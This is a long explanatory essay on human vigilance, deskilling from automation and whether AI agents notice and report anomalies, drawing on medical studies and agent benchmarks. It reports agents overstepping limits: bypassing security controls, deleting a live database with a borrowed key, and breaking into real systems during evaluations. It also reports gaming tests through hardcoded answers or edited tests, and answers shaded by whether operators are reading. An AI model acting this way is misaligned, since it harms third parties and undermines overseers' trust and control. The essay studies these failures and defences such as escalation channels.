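Even a skilled person needs to know what the system has been doing recently. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called to an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

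Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose an agent restarts a server whenever its memory fills up. The restarts go from weekly to daily to hourly, and customers notice nothing until restarting no longer helps. An engineer restarting the server by hand would have been annoyed enough to investigate by the third day in a row. The agent's log records every restart, so an alarm on how often they happen can replace this signal.

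Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, and she relied on reasoning, with only brief references to experiments. Her argument applies to AI agents wherever people must still take over from them. It matters less if the agent can handle every failure or shut the system down safely.

### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

People who watch for rare events miss more of them as time passes. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, says that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do this job, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails.

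Plants often made operators write down readings at regular times to keep them attentive. Bainbridge objects that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators do notice odd behaviour in the readings they use to control the process, but may be poor at spotting changes in the others. This supports the idea that people notice things because they are doing the work, and will lose that ability if they are asked only to watch.

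The half-hour limit applies to a display on which almost nothing happens, while the displays in the Canadian nuclear plants change constantly. An engineer who reviews an agent's reports is between these two cases, because there is plenty to read but very little of it is wrong.

Better agents make the reviewer's job harder. Suppose an engineer reviews 200 of an agent's actions every working day. If one action in 1,000 is a serious mistake, the engineer will come across one about every week. If the agent improves to one in 100,000, that becomes one about every two years, and the engineer may have stopped looking long before then. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which finds that organisations may have to spend more to keep people vigilant as AI errors become rarer. Total harm could still fall, because a reviewer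 who misses all of the improved agent's mistakes lets through fewer than one who catches 90% of the original agent's.

### Did doctors get worse at finding polyps?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. Colonoscopy is a good test of whether people lose the ability to notice things when they use AI, because the signs can be slight and laboratory analysis can confirm what the doctor found.

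*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, colonoscopies were done with or without AI depending on the date, so the doctors kept switching between the two. The study compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the tool. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of almost 28 years in practice.

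Before the AI tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies done without the tool was 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5) that remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, so the tool seemed to help compared with unaided work in the same months, but not compared with the months before it arrived.

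The number of advanced adenomas found, which are the more dangerous growths, hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. The lost detections may therefore have been mostly of minor growths, but the study found too few advanced adenomas to support firm conclusions about them.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave reasons for caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of colonoscopies in the comparison rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and the doctors may only have changed their habits.

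The workload objection is weaker than it looks, because the doctors may have replaced one kind of colonoscopy with another instead of doing twice as many. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. But this raises a different problem, because patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

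The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, with the five women accounting for about two-thirds of them. Detection also fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which results that were unusually high partly by luck return to normal.

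Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's title, suggest that doctors may be reallocating their skill. A doctor who expects the tool to spot growths might put more effort into exposing every part of the bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend practicing regularly with AI switched off and checking performance separately with and without it. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for better trials.

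In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after first using AI |
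|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill. The inexperienced group's apparent improvement almost vanished once the analysis adjusted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the tool, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Reliance on AI might therefore weaken detection only temporarily.

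The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss among experienced doctors, because its margin of error includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The tool also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

A Japanese study makes the idea of a temporary effect less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), doctors at one centre worked in rooms with and without AI for three years, and their unaided detection did not decline. They may have been improving for other reasons, which would hide any loss. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the group accepts that unmeasured differences between patients could have affected the results.

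*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and calls it an early signal. That seems right, because the other two studies found no loss. But the doctors in all three studies kept performing colonoscopies themselves. An engineer whose agent handles every routine fault stops practising altogether, so these studies can't show how much skill the engineer would lose.

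### Should an agent answer the alarm first?

In August and September 2026, three software specialists debated this in blog posts. Tane proposes that agents respond to every alert, fix what they can and call a person only for something new, with the evidence already gathered. Engineers would sleep through the night and spend their time judging proposed fixes.

Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many faults but thinks Tane has overlooked the worst case, in which an agent does not recognise that it cannot fix a fault. The agent may try several fixes and make matters worse before anyone calls a person, who then has to work out what the original fault did and what the agent did. Hochstein can even imagine engineers fighting agents that keep repeating failed fixes.

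Part of Hochstein's worry comes from a conference talk in which OpenAI described security incidents at its own company and at Hugging Face, another AI company. Agents had exploited previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls and finish their tasks. Hochstein argues that a colleague who did this would seem unreasonable, and that engineers can usually predict what their colleagues will do. People also make faults worse, as the Kegworth pilots did when they shut down the healthy engine, so the question is whether agents would do so more often or in ways that are harder to untangle.

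The agent's permissions make a large difference. For a first trial, Tane suggests letting the agent only read logs and metrics, so it couldn't make the fault worse by changing the system. Tane's full proposal also includes automatic fixes, which are what Hochstein fears.

Sylvain Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, worries that engineers will lose practice when agents handle routine faults. Engineers develop intuition by handling these faults, where mistakes are fairly safe. Kalache predicts that the average repair time will fall but complex faults will take much longer to fix.

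The average repair time could fall while hard faults take longer to fix. Suppose a company has 95 routine faults a year that take 30 minutes each and five hard ones that take four hours each. Agents cut the routine repairs to five minutes, but engineers who are out of practice need eight hours for each hard one. The average falls from about 41 minutes to 29, even though the hard faults last twice as long. A company that wants to test Kalache's prediction would have to report the hard faults separately.

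As a remedy, Kalache recommends realistic simulations, which his employer offers with a partner. He points to airline pilots, who regularly rehearse engine failures. But he also describes TransAsia Flight 235, whose crew misidentified an engine problem and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning, so simulator training does not always prevent this mistake. Bainbridge had also recommended simulators, but she noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies. She also recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift, which a software team could adapt by having engineers handle some routine alerts themselves.

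None of the three gives figures on how agents or engineers performed, and engineers' own impressions would not be conclusive. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The experiment measured speed rather than skill, and the tools have improved since, but it shows how badly people can misjudge the effect of AI on their own work.

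Tane suggests a simple test in which a team picks its noisiest alert, has an agent assess it each time before an engineer looks, and counts how often the engineer concludes anything that the agent didn't. Two weeks of this would show whether the agent can handle a familiar alert. It would show little about rare faults and nothing about problems that trigger no alert.

Tane's plan also gives an agent little room to report unease. In his view, an investigation that ends with the message "something looks off" has failed, and the only valid result is a proposed change to the code. An agent with a well-founded suspicion but no proof would have to close the case or keep investigating until it had evidence to bring to an engineer. Nurses face the same difficulty in hospitals that don't let them call the rapid response team on worry alone.

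## Do AI agents notice when something is out of place?

For an agent to notice and respond to something out of place, the odd fact first has to enter its context, which is the text and images the model can read when it chooses its next step. The agent then has to treat the fact as odd and either change course or tell someone.

People can fail at any of these points. The operators at Texas City never saw inflow compared with outflow. The trainee nurse saw the baby's temperature fall four times but thought he was only cold. Rodney Rocha knew something was wrong but didn't send his memo.

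Most tests of agents record only whether the agent finished its task, so they can't show which step failed. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by leaving the answers where agents would come across them.

### Answers in plain sight

The researchers planted a complete, working solution to each task in three existing sets of test tasks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs such as processing files, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix. For both, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. AppWorld consists of everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as sending messages. Its solution was an extra command, described on the help page as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

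A solution counted as discovered when it appeared in the output of a command the agent ran. It counted as used if any later command mentioned it, even just to open the file. Three models attempted each task ten times.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it used the solution | Success of gpt-oss-120b without and with a planted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5%, 55.9% |
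| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9%, 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% | 40.5%, 43.1% |

OpenAI's freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b was shown the AppWorld help page in 97.5% of runs and called the solution command in 0.5%. It failed 57% of its AppWorld runs, although that command would have given it the answer. In one run, it had to message friends and roommates who had no Venmo account. Its written reasoning listed "solution" among the available apps, between a note-taking app and a bill-splitting app, then moved on to the phone app without commenting on it.

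A second language model read the agents' reasoning for three steps after each sighting of the solution, to find out what happened between seeing it and using it. On Terminal-Bench, out of every 100 runs by gpt-oss-120b, the agent came across the solution in about 81 and used it in 37. In about 22 of the other 44, its reasoning never mentioned the solution, and in another 20 it mentioned the solution without planning to look at it. In more than 96% of the SWE-Bench runs where the solution went unused, the reasoning didn't mention it. Most failures therefore seem to happen when the agent has the odd fact in its context but doesn't treat it as odd.

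### Were the agents refusing to cheat?

An agent that found a solution but left it unused out of honesty would look inattentive in this study. Engländer and colleagues checked for a related explanation, that agents suspected a trap, and found no such case. But the second model had to sort each run into one of five categories, none of which was for avoiding cheating. The closest was a stated preference for solving the task independently, which accounted for between 0.2% and 4.9% of the unused solutions.

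Other results in the paper make honesty an unlikely explanation on Terminal-Bench. The researchers repeated the test with the solution in README.md, a common name for an instructions file. An agent can't know the file contains the answer until it opens it, so it has no ethical reason to avoid it, yet the rate of use barely changed (37.5% against 37.1%). The standard instructions for these runs also told agents to investigate every file they found before continuing.

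AppWorld is harder to judge, because the help page labelled the command as the solution and there was no unlabelled version. An agent that declined to cheat would probably mention the command in its reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b didn't in 78% of these cases. But models don't write down everything that influences them, so it may have deliberately avoided the command without saying so. This objection applies most strongly to the 0.5% figure, the most striking in the study.

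A capable agent also has less reason to look for help. GLM-4.7, another downloadable model, solved 63% of the AppWorld tasks without any planted solution and used the solution in only 0.3% of runs. The study didn't give the same tasks to programmers, who might also ignore a stray file if their work was going well. Freund had the valgrind warning in his test results for weeks before he realized it mattered.

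The researchers measured whether agents used what they found, not whether they reported it. An engineer who found an answer key on a company's server might reasonably leave it unopened and report it. The researchers would have counted an agent that did the same as having ignored the key.

### What makes agents more likely to use what they find

With longer reasoning, gpt-oss-120b was considerably more likely to use the solutions it discovered on Terminal-Bench. It used them 18% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting, 37% at the middle one and 46% at the highest. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every setting.

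Instructions also helped. The model used the solution in 23% of runs with a basic prompt and in 37% when told to investigate all files. In a separate test, the researchers interrupted the agent when it first came across the file and asked whether anything it had seen could be relevant, which raised use of the solution to 53%. The model could evidently recognise the file's relevance when asked, much as the neonatal nurses could describe their cues once an interviewer asked the right questions.

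Adding a file-editing tool to the plain command line had the opposite effect on SWE-Bench, cutting the model's use of solutions from 16.0% of runs to 8.4% in one agent program and from 17.4% to 11.3% in another. The researchers suspect that an agent with a dedicated editor starts editing before it has looked around. But the agents also solved more tasks with the editor, so the paper's claim that the most curious set-ups perform best holds for its prompts but not for its tools.

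The researchers trained one version of the model Command A Reasoning on varied command-line tasks and another only on AppWorld tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version succeeded more often in a single attempt (44% against 35%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Over ten attempts, it used the solution at least once on 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the other version. All three repeats of the training showed this gap in use.

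Engländer and colleagues suggest that models learn to look for particular information, and not to react to information they weren't looking for, because they learn from examples in which an expert runs a command and gets roughly what the expert wanted. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers tried three kinds of extra training to correct the habit, and none worked.

The study tested only downloadable models from 2025, which were well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may well do better on Terminal-Bench, since more reasoning greatly increased how often models used the solution there. Even the older models could use what they found, though not reliably. In ten attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the three models used the solution at least once on 80% to 93% of tasks.

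### Carrying on as if the last step had worked

In ordinary work, an odd fact is more often a sign that something has gone wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects situations in which agents tend to act on things that aren't true. One kind is an "unexpected environmental transition", where the agent acts and its surroundings don't change as it expected.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to message several employees about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson but gets the command slightly wrong, so the screen still shows Mike's conversation. The agent carries on as if it had switched and sends Mark's password to Mike, even though Mike's name at the top of the conversation was in its context.

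Zhang and colleagues freeze a situation like this just before the mistake and ask different models for the next action, so every model faces the same decision. They found that even the best models of the time made such errors, and that open and closed models differed less than they expected. This makes it slightly less likely that the planted solutions went unused only because the models were open. But they built the test from situations where agents had already failed, so it can't measure how often agents miss such signs in everyday work.

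The collection also includes unexpected pop-up advertisements and surveys that an agent should ignore. Attackers can also plant instructions in web pages for agents to find. An agent that acted on every surprising file would be easy to hijack, so a useful agent has to investigate or report something odd without simply obeying it.

An agent can also react wrongly to an oddity. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the software when its login details failed. It decided to fix this by deleting some stored data, and used an access key from an unrelated file to delete storage that turned out to hold the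 live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the cloud provider, Railway, didn't ask for confirmation. Railway later recovered the data, as Abdelwahab confirmed on its blog.

The agent treated the failed login as an obstacle to remove rather than a sign that it might have misunderstood where it was. Needing a key from an unrelated file should have been another reason to stop and ask.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." This is weak evidence of what went on before the deletion, although many people read it as a confession. The agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to an angry customer. People explain their own judgements poorly in similar circumstances, and there is no good reason to trust a model's explanation more.

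### 1,280 normal episodes

Some agents now run scientific experiments, where much of the job is noticing odd results. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose ideas, write code, run experiments and draft papers. The researchers used it in more than ten fields and catalogued what went wrong.

They call one of the most serious problems "anomaly blindness". In their example, a trained policy, the program that controls a robot, never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes. Every episode reported normal completion, and the system detected no problem. In other robotics experiments, videos showed grippers closing on empty air and objects floating. A person could see at once that the runs had failed, but the agents treated the videos as normal evidence.

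Sun and colleagues describe related failures in which agents noticed a bad result but explained it away. They treated a five-metre error in following a target as acceptable. In another case, the scoring in a search program had been reversed, so the program kept pursuing its worst options. When asked about the poor performance, the agent gave a plausible explanation of how the search method explores, but never checked the scores.

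The researchers argue that agents miss anomalies because they have no internal model of what to expect. That may be true in robotics, but Engländer and colleagues found that a single question could make a model use a file it would otherwise have ignored, which suggests that models sometimes have the knowledge they need. A simple rule could also have caught the robot's failure, since a count of its contacts with the target would have been zero, but someone would have had to think of that check beforehand.

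The system's own builders noticed these cases but did not report how many anomalies the agents caught. Sun and colleagues also say the limits they found will change as models improve.

Agents assigned to find faults can have the opposite problem. An appendix that Agon itself generated reports that an auditing agent found serious problems in all 105 of its audits of one project. Every audit may have been right, since the project had run for 22 rounds without any checks. But an auditor that always raises an alarm doesn't help tell sound experiments from bad ones.

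Sun and colleagues also cite SPOT, a 2025 test by Son and colleagues in which models looked for errors in published papers. The best model found 21.1% of the known errors, and only 6.1% of its reports were correct. The test is old for this field, but it is one of the few that measure false alarms as well as misses.

### Models that explained the evidence away

Anthropic's tests provide the most detailed evidence of a model seeing signs of trouble and continuing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

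At first Anthropic thought the models had "arguably reasonably" assumed that everything they reached was part of the simulation. In September, it published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and revised this view. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that one obstacle "smells like the REAL internet", but in its next step concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. After that, it treated signs that the internet was real as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

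Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the output to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, which nobody did with the model during the incident. The copies also saw the output without the earlier context, where Anthropic had said the exercise was a simulation, and it was reasonable to give that assurance some weight. But these differences are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

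Klein and colleagues predicted that people who explain away the first few discrepancies will grow more attached to their original story, and the rest of the evidence fits that prediction. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. Later, when it had seen more evidence, that figure fell close to zero, then rose to around 30% near the end.

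Recognising the evidence also didn't reliably change what the model did. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route every time only when it was told outright that it had reached a live computer on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

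The model's recent activity also affected whether it stopped. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, and in 40% if it had taken three steps since the reminder.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of cases. But when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

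When an agent is asked whether anything seems wrong, its answer can depend on who it thinks will read it. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when Anthropic described the reply as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. An operator who asks may therefore get a more reassuring answer than the agent would give in private.

### Agents that stopped, or tried to

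In one of the four incidents, an unreleased research model stopped by itself, but only after it had broken into some systems. It had spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and had wrongly concluded that they were a sealed copy of the internet. Much later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

That was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when a made-up company name replaced the real one. So the model was responding to real evidence and raised no false alarms in these replays, but it rarely reacted to that evidence.

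The same model stopped far more often after Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking the environment was broken. It then gave up in every replay that started where its original target disappeared, and in 40% of those that started while it was working out whether the internet was real.

During an exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort. The command failed because of an error in Anthropic's software. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it kept searching and broke into a third party's system. Although it had noticed that its task was impossible, it rarely considered that the system it entered might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise, raising that possibility in only 1% of its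 reasoning steps.

Newer models do better, though not consistently. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate what they would do on the real internet. When Anthropic replayed parts of the original incidents, both newer models usually backed off more often than the older models, but at one point in the research model's run Opus 5 almost never backed off.

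Anthropic is assessing its own products here, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. The four incidents also can't show how often models notice that something is wrong. Anthropic searched its records for signs of internet access but counted only the cases in which a model had broken into a real system. A run in which a model found the open connection and left it alone wouldn't be among the four.

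Noticing also didn't help when nobody read what the agent wrote. Mythos 5's remark about the real internet went unread in a stored transcript until July, when Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by its own models.

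## Can an AI agent be built to say that something seems wrong?

Mythos 5's remark about the real internet was the closest thing in Anthropic's four incidents to a nurse's worry. The remark was right and came before there was proof, but nobody read it in time.

A nurse's worry helps a patient only if it comes early, is right often enough for colleagues to take it seriously, and reaches someone who can act. An agent's warning has to meet the same conditions. Even nurses' worries often don't meet the last one. At the Mayo Clinic, providers came to the bedside for fewer than half of the most serious worries.

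### When is a warning worth giving?

How often an agent's warnings need to be right depends on how much harm missed trouble and false alarms do. Let p be the chance of trouble, M the loss from missing it and F the loss from a false alarm. The average loss is p × M if the agent stays silent and (1 − p) × F if it warns, because silence does harm only when there is trouble and a warning does harm only when there is none. The agent should therefore warn when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p being greater than F ÷ (F + M). This assumes that a timely warning prevents the whole loss.

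Suppose an agent updates an online shop's database. A bad update costs £5,000 in lost orders if nobody stops it, and a needless check costs £100 of an engineer's time. The agent should warn an engineer whenever the chance that an update is bad is above 100 ÷ 5,100, or about 2%.

About 1% of updates are bad, so the agent should normally say nothing. If it sees something odd that is only three times as likely with a bad update as with a good one, the odds that the update is bad rise from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99, a probability of 2.9%. The agent should then speak up, although it will be wrong 97% of the time.

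The rule considers each warning separately, but engineers who get many false alarms start to skip warnings. The table compares two versions of the agent over a month with ten bad updates.

| | Agent that warns readily | Agent that warns sparingly |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 109 | 20 |
| Bad updates among them | 9 | 6 |
| Cost if engineers check every warning | £15,000 | £21,400 |
| Cost if engineers check one in three | £38,300 | £40,500 |

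The agent that warns readily is cheaper in both rows. But engineers who would check all 20 of the quieter agent's warnings may not keep checking 109, most of them false. If they check only a third of the 109, the agent that warns readily costs £38,300, against £21,400 for the quieter one. A false alarm does more harm than the £100 spent checking it, because it also makes engineers less likely to read the next warning.

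An agent can often reduce these losses before it asks anyone. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that an uncertain agent can act, ask or gather more information, and that a doubt that is acceptable before a reversible action may be unacceptable before an irreversible one. In the formula, being able to undo an action lowers M. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a related rule that an agent should hand over a decision only when the person's expected losses plus the burden of asking are lower than the agent's own expected losses. An engineer who has never seen the database may not meet that condition.

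### Asking an agent how confident it is

The rule needs a value for p, and the simplest way to get one is to ask the agent. Its answers should be calibrated, meaning that work it rates at 70% succeeds about 70% of the time. They must also be higher for good work than for bad, which the AUROC measures. An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks and always says "35%" is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't show which tasks failed.

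In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read the finished code, which it could not run, and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
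| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Engineers can correct overconfidence afterwards by scaling the estimates down, but scaling can't improve an AUROC this close to chance.

The agents did grow doubtful when they looked at half-finished work. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But the estimates fell at least as much on tasks that went on to succeed as on tasks that failed, so the doubt, like the worries in the invented jumpy unit, gave almost no information about which tasks would fail.

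Telling the second agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one case, a one-line fix looked sensible and got a rating of 85%. The agent told to look for bugs gave it 25% because it found that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information, and the fix did fail. With this prompt, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, while GPT-5.2 Codex just gave lower ratings across the board. With 100 tasks, even Claude's gain could be chance, but it fits the finding that nurses who are already looking for trouble make better sense of early cues.

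*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five downloadable models answer hard research questions by searching the web and rate their confidence at every step. The study used AUROC to measure how well those ratings separated successful runs from failed ones, with 0.5 equal to chance. The average AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 when the work was 90% complete, then rose to 0.85 at the final answer. Average confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

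The agents often changed the direction of their search. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5 per run. A low rating halfway through a run often applied to a line of search the agent was about to drop.

Li and colleagues also tested a simple alarm that went off whenever confidence was below 90%. At the halfway point, it caught 96% of the failing runs, but it did so by flagging about 93% of all runs. Only 64% of its warnings were correct, compared with an average failure rate of 62% across all runs, which gave it a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.1. People would soon stop reading such warnings. At the end of the work, the same alarm had a ratio of about 4.5.

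A warning at the end is useful for a web search because the agent can start again. Li and colleagues found that restarting worked better than making the agent pause and rethink along the way. But a warning at the end is too late if the agent has already deleted a database. Ratings made halfway through a task were more informative on command-line tasks, where the AUROC for three models was between 0.66 and 0.78. Commands have lasting effects, so agents may change direction less and their early doubts may stay relevant.

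Training can improve an agent's confidence ratings. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model at each step according to how well its confidence matched the eventual result. The reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% confidence gives an average reward of 0.79, while stating 90% gives 0.43.

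On recorded runs in three simple environments, including a simulated shopping site, training raised the AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Some of the gain came from how many steps the agent had taken and how much it had written. A formula using only those two factors did as well as the trained model or better in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed their effect, the trained model still scored 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained one was near chance.

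The trained model had mostly learned to identify which tasks were too hard for it, which it could do from the first step. It was much worse at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An operator needs that second ability. The neonatal nurse, for example, had to see that this particular baby was getting worse, not just know that premature babies are at risk.

### Training agents to stop and ask

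A confidence rating helps only if the agent acts on it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task was sound and the other was identical except for one change that gave the agent a reason not to go ahead, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records. An agent got credit for a pair only if it finished the sound task and refused or asked a question in the other, so an agent that always objected would score zero.

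The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, models handled 81% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59% of the flawed ones. They did worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, getting 28% of pairs right, and noticing such conflicts is a large part of an experienced operator's work.

Some agents objected only after doing the damage. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight, then found no suitable seat and told the traveller that the rebooking had failed. The models were also about as likely to refuse or ask when a task would change something (63%) as when it only produced a report (62%). Under the rule for warnings, they should have been quicker to speak up when a mistake would do more harm.

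*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential facts removed or muddled. The agents could recover these facts by asking a simulated colleague specific questions. Most of the gaps became apparent only once an agent had started work. With all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39%, and it was the best of the four models tested. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10%.

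When OpenAI's models failed, they rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often did, and in 45% of one class of failures it submitted the work even though it had acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for a question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and received a further reward at the end based on the share of gaps it had found. The model asked more useful questions and fewer useless ones, and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it learned something general about recognising when it lacked information. Another training method, *CLEAT* (2026), produced an agent that asked a question for 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases overall.

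Ordinary use provides some evidence as well. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be asking at the right moments. Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and most stops were not warnings.

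### Giving agents somewhere to report a concern

An agent that finds something wrong with its task may have nobody to ask. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, studied this with nine programming problems whose automatic tests were faulty, so a correct program could fail them. Agents in this position sometimes cheat by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the tests.

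Gomez gave some agents a tool for reporting a faulty test to an independent authority, others a written policy against cheating, others both, and others neither. Each of eight leading models made 45 attempts in each condition.

| Condition | Attempts in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Policy only | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never cheated, and the agents solved as many problems as before. They used the tool in 26% of attempts, compared with 16% when they had the tool but no policy. In an earlier study by Gomez, a reporting channel cut harmful actions in a simulated blackmail scenario from 39% to 1%.

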